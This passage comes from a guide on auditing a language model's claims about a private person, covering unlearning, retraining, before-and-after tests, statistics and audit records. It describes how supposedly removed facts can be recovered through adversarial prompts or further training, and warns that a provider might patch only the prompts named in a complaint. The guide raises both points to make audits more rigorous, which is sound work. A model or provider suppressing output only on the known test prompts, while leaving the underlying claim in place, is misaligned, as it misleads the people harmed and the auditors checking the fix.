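Unlearning can also replace one false claim with another. Jin and colleagues noticed that models trained to answer "I do not know" usually refused, while gradient ascent and related methods tended to produce a wrong answer. One method deliberately trained the model to prefer invented descriptions of the person, and the model's score on a test of general factual questions fell from 53.5 to 25.8. If a claim that Jane Doe resigned over missing money replaces the claim that she was dismissed, the developer has made things worse, but a program that searches only for the old claim would record a success.

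Removing several people from the model at once did more damage to related facts. Gradient ascent began to break the model at 30 people, which is a small number for a company with many millions of users. Training the model to say "I do not know" held up better.

RWKU is weaker evidence about Jane Doe than about Stephen King because it tests true facts about famous people, and the researchers kept only questions that Llama 3 could already answer. A false claim about a private person may be easier to remove because less training text supports it. But if the model made up the claim, the developer may have no text to unlearn from. Jin and colleagues dealt with missing text by having the model write descriptions of each person. With gradient ascent, using these descriptions did less damage to the model's knowledge of related facts than using Wikipedia passages.

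### How removed facts can return

Developers keep changing their models after release, and a removed fact can come back when they do. Staufer notes that people can often recover supposedly removed information through adversarial prompts or further training. A small amount of new training on the same subject can be enough, because unlearning may have suppressed the fact without erasing it.

*RepSelect* (2026) shows how researchers now test whether a deletion worked. It removes facts about ten people in RWKU from a model at once, using 801 passages about them. A simulated attacker then trains the model on a random 400 of those passages, and 164 fill-in-the-blank sentences measure how many facts have returned. Giving the attacker only half of the text makes the test more informative, because any returning fact that appears only in the other half must have survived the removal, since the model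 cannot have learned it from the attacker.

Compression may have a similar effect. Companies often store a model's weights with fewer digits to make it cheaper to run. Unlearning tends to change each weight only slightly, so rounding can cancel some of these changes. A developer might test the full model, find that the claim is gone, and release a compressed version in which it is back. The auditor should test the version that people actually use and ask the developer which version it tested.

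### Retraining

CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy. The developer corrects or deletes the text in its training data and trains the model again, so that the unwanted text never affects the new weights. This is extremely expensive for a large model, and CNIL accepts that a developer can refuse if the cost is out of proportion to the harm. In CNIL's example, a developer may in principle refuse a public figure's request to be erased from a model that correctly informs users about public figures' roles. But CNIL says some solution is needed if a model trained on insurance cases reveals how much a particular person received for a claim. CNIL counts a false accusation of a crime among the harms that strengthen a request.

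A developer can also collect requests and handle them together the next time it trains a model. If that will not happen within the GDPR's time limit, CNIL suggests using filters in the meantime. An auditor may therefore see a filter's errors or stock phrases first, and a new model months later. The developer might then remove the filter, so it is important to test again at that point.

Retraining changes answers about everyone, which makes its effect on answers about one person harder to isolate. It also may not remove invented claims like the murder story about Holmen. If people can download the model, old copies keep working. CNIL recommends that developers encourage people who have earlier versions to delete or replace them, but Jane Doe cannot check whether they do.

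### A before-and-after test

The simplest way to check a correction is to ask the model the same questions before and after it. The auditor also needs prompts that the provider has never seen, because a provider can fix the answers to the prompts in the complaint without fixing the model's other answers about the person. Finally, the auditor needs to ask about other people as controls, since the correction should not change those answers.

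1. Before sending the complaint, write 40 prompts that could bring out the claim and choose 20 of them at random. Ask each of the 20 ten times, in new sessions.
2. Do not type the other 20 into any of the provider's products. Everything sent to the chatbot or the API may end up in the provider's logs, so a prompt is only fresh if nobody has used it there.
3. Choose the controls. Besides invented names, include a real person, such as a colleague who has agreed to take part, to see whether correct facts about other people survive. A namesake is useful too if the provider may have blocked the name.
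4. After the provider reports that it has made the correction, ask all 40 prompts ten times each, with the same settings as before. Repeat the control questions, and try a sample of everything in both the chat product and the API.
5. Add the questions most likely to get around the remedy: misspelt names, unfinished sentences, reverse questions, follow-up facts and other languages. Count these separately.
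6. Sort the answers into those that repeat the claim, correct it, don't mention it, refuse or stop with an error, or make a new false claim.
7. Repeat the test after a month and whenever the model changes.

Drawing the prompts at random matters because the fresh ones have no result from before the correction. If the split was random, the original 20 give a fair estimate of how the model would have done on the fresh 20 before the correction.

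Many people will complain before they think of testing the model. They may still be able to get a baseline if the API offers a dated version of the model from before the correction. That version will lack the chat product's filters and instructions, so the auditor should also use the API to test the new version when comparing the two.

The following results are invented:

| Questions | Before | After |
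|---|---|---|
| Original prompts: the hospital dismissed Jane Doe | 62 of 200 | 3 of 200 |
| Fresh prompts: the hospital dismissed Jane Doe | Not asked | 24 of 200 |
| Invented names: the hospital dismissed this person | 4 of 200 | 3 of 200 |
| Colleague: her real employer | 90 of 200 | 86 of 200 |

On the original prompts, the claim fell from 31% of answers to 1.5%, which is no higher than the rate for the invented names. The colleague's results hardly changed, so a general update or a new tendency to refuse questions about private people probably doesn't explain the drop. But the claim still appears in 12% of answers to the fresh prompts. If the random draw was fair, the correction helped there too, but much less than on the prompts the provider could have seen, which gives Jane Doe good grounds to write back.

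### How much three answers in 200 prove

The rate of 1.5% is only an estimate, and another 200 answers might contain one repetition of the claim, or seven. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The usual textbook formula works badly for rates near zero. Here it would run from −0.2% to 3.2%, and a rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval avoids this:

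(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of answers and z is 1.96. For 3 of 200, this gives about 0.5% to 4.3%. For the 62 of 200 before the correction, it gives about 25% to 38%. The two intervals are far apart, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the fall. However, at 4.3%, about one answer in 23 would still contain the claim.

The 200 answers came from 20 prompts with ten answers each, and answers to the same prompt tend to be alike, so the formula's assumption of independence doesn't hold. Suppose all three repetitions came from the question "Why did Jane Doe leave her last job?" The auditor then has one prompt that produced the claim in three of ten answers and 19 that never produced it.

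Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. It is 0 if the prompt makes no difference and 1 if every answer to a prompt is the same. In this example ρ comes to about 0.22, so the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.22, or about 3. The 200 answers are worth only about 67 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 0.3% to 8.0%. Using more prompts with fewer answers each would narrow it more than collecting extra answers to the same 20.

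The average also hides the most useful result, which is that the rate for that one question is 30%, about the same as the average for all 20 prompts before the correction. With only ten answers, the estimate is imprecise (the interval runs from about 11% to 60%), but a future employer could easily ask this question. The auditor should give the provider the exact question, ask for another correction, and then test with new wordings.

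Even if none of the 200 answers had contained the claim, its rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, by the rule of three. That result also wouldn't show that the developer had deleted anything. A filter can keep the claim out of every answer without changing the model's weights, and a model that has learned to refuse questions may still complete a sentence with the claim.

If a claim was rare before a correction, finding it in none of the sampled answers afterward may not show that anything changed. Holmen has a screenshot of one answer, which doesn't establish how often ChatGPT produced the murder story before. If the story appeared in 1% of answers about him, there was a 13% chance that a sample of 200 would not contain it even if OpenAI had done nothing.

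## Writing the audit report

The auditor's results will go to people who did not see the audit, such as the developer's privacy staff, a lawyer or a regulator. These readers need enough detail to repeat the questions and count the answers again. The auditor has to save that detail during the audit, because the model may no longer be available by the time anyone disputes a result.

### The record to keep

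Researchers often don't record exactly which model they used. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology and found that only 14% of mentions of closed models gave an exact version. It proposes a checklist that also covers the access route, any memory, search or tools, the model's retirement date, the number of calls and the cost. An audit of a person needs all of this and some other items. The example entries below are invented and belong to a sample report on Jane Doe that continues later.

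| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Person | Jane Doe, teacher, Stuttgart; one known namesake in Nashville |
| System | "Model X", version of 3 November 2026, through the provider's own API; no retirement date announced as of 10 November |
| Settings | Temperature 1; no system prompt, search, tools or memory; a new session for every question |
| Dates | 10 to 14 November 2026, with the time of each answer |
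| Calls | 3,500, half of them about control names |
| Failed calls | 14 errors, all repeated; the software waited up to 60 seconds for each answer |
| Prompts | Every prompt in full, in the original language |
| Control names | 100 invented names of German women, each checked with a web search |
| Merging rules | "Accused", "charged" and "convicted" stay separate; a person checked every merge of a serious claim |
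| Raw answers | All 3,500, including refusals |
| Not tested | Medical conditions, at Jane Doe's request |

The data protection attorney whom Staufer and Morehouse consulted about using LMP2 results in erasure requests wanted the tool to state the number of API calls and how reliably the model produced each piece of personal data, in addition to timestamps, model versions, prompts and shareable chat links. LMP2's confidence figure can badly overstate that reliability, so a count with an interval is better, for example "12 of 300 answers, 95% interval 2% to 7%".

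The merging rules can affect an audit's results more than the auditor might expect. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) ranked eight models by how consistently they analysed the structure of prompts. Some prompts had gone through more than one round of testing, and there were two reasonable rules for combining the rounds. Switching rules changed the results for four models and moved the overall figure by 7 percentage points. The auditor should choose the merging rules before counting, then recount the serious claims under a stricter or looser rule to see whether the result holds.

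Sarkar's study also shows why failed calls belong in the record. One model returned nothing in 27 logged attempts, and Sarkar first treated it as inaccessible. The most likely cause turned out to be the time limit in Sarkar's own software, but the provider had retired the model by then, so nobody could check. In an audit, the same mistake could lead the auditor to record a slow answer about Jane Doe as a refusal.

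Staufer and colleagues recommend stating the scope of an audit, partly because some of their readers took a correct answer as proof that the model had memorised that answer. The auditor should explain what counts as an association, what the answers alone can show, how much evidence is enough, and whether the results are meant to inform the person, help the developer fix a problem or support a legal claim.

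### Keeping evidence from the chat product

OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* asks people who want a claim removed for links to specific ChatGPT chats, detailed reasons and proof of identity. OpenAI also states that it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts", so Jane Doe should attach proof that the claim is false, such as a letter from her employer or a criminal record certificate.

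A shared link cannot prove that ChatGPT's memory was off. ChatGPT sometimes lists the memories and past chats that influenced an answer, but OpenAI notes that this list may be incomplete and that shared links leave it out. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a link from a personal account shows the chat as it stood when the user created or last updated the link. The link stops working if the user deletes the chat or the account.

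The safest setting is a temporary chat. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that choosing "Unpersonalized" before the first message turns off memory, custom instructions and plugins. A screen recording should show this choice. A temporary chat appears in the user's history only if they save it before leaving, but saving turns it into a regular chat that memory can draw on later. Anyone who plans to save chats during an audit should also turn off memory for the whole account.

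Exporting the account's data gives a second copy. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, the export can take up to seven days to arrive, the download link expires after 24 hours, and deleted chats cannot be recovered. As of February 2026, the files included a time for each message and sometimes the model's name, according to Portable AI Memory's *OpenAI / ChatGPT*, a community guide to the format.

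### Grading each claim

Staufer and colleagues suggest labelling each answer as direct, indirect, inferred or guessed. These labels describe where an answer came from, which an auditor usually can't establish. It is more practical to grade how consistently the system makes a claim, and to mention where the claim came from only when there is separate evidence of its origin.

| Grade | Evidence needed | What the auditor may write |
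|---|---|---|
| Seen once | One complete answer, with its prompt, time and model version | "The system made this claim in 1 of 300 answers." |
| Repeated | At least two answers from separate sessions | "The system made this claim in 12 of 300 answers." |
| Stable across wordings | The most common answer in at least nine of ten neutral wordings, and clearly more common than for control names | "The system usually makes this claim about Jane Doe, however the question is worded." |
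| Stable across languages | The same, and also the most common answer in at least two other languages | "The system usually makes this claim in German, English and French." |
| Probably stored | Control names almost never produce it, and evidence from outside the model points to a source | "The model probably learned this from text about Jane Doe." |

The threshold is nine of ten wordings because eight would not establish a majority. If a claim comes first in eight of ten, the auditor can be 95% confident only that it would come first in more than about 49% of similar wordings. With nine of ten, the figure is about 61%. A neutral wording neither contains the claim nor assumes it.

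If the model makes a claim about as often for control names as for Jane Doe, the claim can be graded no higher than "repeated", even if it comes first in all ten wordings, and the auditor should mark it as a default. The auditor gives "probably stored" in addition to another grade, because a model may have learned the name of Jane Doe's school from a German web page and still fail to produce it in French.

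The auditor should also decide in advance how many answers to collect. Someone who stops as soon as an accusation has appeared twice will usually overstate how common it is. For the same reason, the test of ten wordings can't reuse the answers that drew attention to the claim.

Grades don't measure whether a claim is true or harmful, so they shouldn't alone decide the order of the report. A false claim that the person was convicted of a crime belongs on the first page, even if the model made it only once. The person's eye colour, if correct, can go at the back however stable the answer is.

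### A sample report

The figures in this sample are illustrative. Jane Doe is a teacher with two children who moved from Berlin to Stuttgart in 2021. She has no convictions and no employer has ever dismissed her. The auditor put five open prompts in German to Model X, 60 times each, and did the same with the control names. The "wordings" column shows in how many of ten wordings the claim was the most common answer about her.

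| Claim | True? | Jane Doe, of 300 answers (95% interval) | Control names, of 300 | Wordings | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in Stuttgart | Yes | 126 (37–48%) | 9 | 10 | Stable across languages |
| Is a teacher | Yes | 96 (27–37%) | 21 | 9 | Stable across languages |
| Works at her present school | Yes | 54 (14–23%) | 0 | 9 | Stable across wordings; probably stored |
| Has two children | Yes | 45 (11–19%) | 48 | 10 | Repeated; default |
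| Lives in Berlin | Outdated | 24 (5–12%) | 27 | 0 | Repeated; default |
| A hospital dismissed her in 2019 | No | 12 (2–7%) | 1 | 2 | Repeated |
| Has a conviction for fraud | No | 1 (0.1–1.9%) | 0 | 0 | Seen once |

The notes under the table might read as follows:

**Dismissal.** Ten of the 12 answers that made this claim came from the prompt "Write 500 words about Jane Doe". It appeared in 17% of answers to that prompt and in under 1% of answers to the other four. The interval in the table treats all 300 answers as independent, so readers should not use it to predict the rate for any one prompt.

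**School.** The model gave the school's name for none of the 100 control names, so the chance of guessing it is probably below 3%. At 3%, the model is 97% likely to have stored the claim if the prior probability was 50%, 79% if it was 10%, and 25% if it was 1%. The school's staff page has been in a public web archive since 2022, which supports the higher priors.

Jane Doe did live in Berlin, but the model also answers "Berlin" for control names. There is no sign that it learned her old address.

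**Conviction.** The claim did not recur in 100 further answers to questions about a criminal record. The full answer is in the archive.

**What the audit did not find.** The 300 answers contained 2,400 mentions of 140 distinct claims. Of these claims, 36 appeared once and 18 twice. At least another 36 claims probably remain unseen, and every eight further answers would add about one new claim. A claim that never appeared would occur in less than about 1% of answers, averaged across the five prompts. These estimates cover open questions in German with search off, and many of the unseen claims would be inventions. The audit did not test medical conditions.

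### Three plans for three kinds of access

| | Data subject with an afternoon | Independent auditor with the API | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 20 answers, and 20 for control names | 300 and 300 | 300 and 300 |
| List of properties | None | 49 properties, ten answers each, and the same for control names (980) | The same, plus about 1.2 million scored sentences |
| Wordings | Two serious claims, ten wordings, one answer each, and the same for control names (40) | Six questions, ten wordings, ten answers each, and the same for control names (1,200) | The same |
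| Other languages | None | Two languages, six questions, 30 answers each, and the same for control names (720) | The same |
| Total | 80 chats | 3,500 requests | 3,500 requests and the scored sentences |
| Highest realistic grade | Stable across wordings | Stable across languages; sometimes probably stored | Probably stored |

At three minutes each, 80 chats take four hours. Twenty open answers are enough to find what the product usually claims about someone, but there is a 36% chance of missing a claim that appears in 5% of answers. The data subject should use the remaining chats to test the two most damaging claims rather than the whole list. A claim that appears in nine of ten answers, each to a different wording of the question, qualifies for the grade "stable across wordings" without further repeats.

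The sample report is based on the independent auditor's plan. Each additional question takes 320 requests: 200 for different wordings and 120 for the two other languages. The auditor should also run each prompt that produced a serious claim 10 or 20 times in the chat product, because OpenAI asks for links to chats and API results don't have them.

A regulator should start by checking the company's logs for how often real users have received a claim about Jane Doe. If it has access to log-probabilities or the weights, it can also run WikiMem, which uses 1,111 sentences per claim. Testing 50 claims takes 55,550 sentences, and running the same test on 20 control names brings the total to about 1.2 million, not counting the corrections for generic and garbled names. The model only has to score these sentences, not write answers. The regulator's biggest advantage is that it can have the developer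 search the training data, which provides the best evidence for "probably stored".

### When the model is retired

A complaint can outlast the model it concerns. noyb's first complaint about ChatGPT was still pending after more than two years, while four of the eight models in Sarkar's study were no longer available within ten weeks. Dong and colleagues found that 71.6% of papers using closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic relied on at least one version that its provider had since marked for retirement or shut down, and about a third used one that had already been shut down. In medical research, 41.6% of the 8,931 model mentions counted in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) involved a model with a retirement date within two years of the publication of the paper that mentioned it.

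Model shutdowns will soon affect the main studies of what models associate with people's names. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. Staufer and Morehouse tested both, and all their results for 303 ordinary people come from GPT-4o. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but its schedule shows only three months for GPT-4o. Preview models may get as little as two weeks' notice.

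An auditor should check the model's retirement date before starting and choose a version that won't be retired soon, unless the complaint concerns an older one. Dong and colleagues suggest three ways to prepare for retirement: releasing the raw answers, naming a downloadable model as a substitute, or stating that nobody will be able to repeat the work exactly. Releasing the raw answers is essential here. A substitute model is no use, because its answers about Jane Doe are not evidence of how GPT-4o answered.

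If the developer replies that the model no longer exists, the auditor can run the same prompts on its replacement and report both sets of results. The old results still matter because people may have acted on the old model's claim. Staufer and Morehouse argue that companies remain responsible for how a retired model processed personal data. OpenAI tells developers that they may in some cases be able to pay for dedicated access to a model after its shutdown date, so a regulator could reasonably ask it to keep a disputed version available.

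### Patched prompts and failed reproductions

A reader needs the exact prompts to check a report, but the developer can also use them to see which answers to fix. The auditor should therefore leave out any prompts kept back for testing a correction. To prove later that these prompts were not written to suit the result, the auditor can include a cryptographic hash of the file that contains them, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. A lawyer can keep the file.

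Developers may also try the published prompts, see nothing wrong and conclude that the report is mistaken. If a developer asks Model X for 500 words about Jane Doe only three times, the dismissal has a 58% chance of not appearing. It takes 17 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. Beside each serious claim, the auditor should give the settings and the number of tries needed for a 95% chance, so that the developer can test it fairly. If the claim still doesn't appear, the developer may have changed the system, and the date and version in the record help narrow down when.

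### Selective quotation

Jane Doe and the developer could each mislead readers by selectively reporting genuine answers. She could publish the one answer that mentions fraud and leave out the 299 that don't. The developer could quote a harmless paragraph about her teaching, or report the 4% average for the dismissal claim without mentioning that one prompt produced it 17% of the time. ChatGPT makes this easier by letting users share a link to a single response without the rest of the chat, so readers may not see a leading question that came before it.

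Every quotation should come with its prompt, the number of answers that made the same claim and the total number of answers. The auditor should also give the developer, and any regulator involved, all the raw answers about Jane Doe, including those to prompts that produced nothing of interest. If the developer runs its own tests, the auditor should ask for the same record, because a failure to reproduce the issue means little without the number of attempts.

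The full archive should not go on the open web, because it contains false accusations next to her real name and may contain claims about other people who share it. A chatbot with web search could find and repeat the accusations, and a future model could learn them from the page. A public version of the report can replace her name with a pseudonym and keep the counts.
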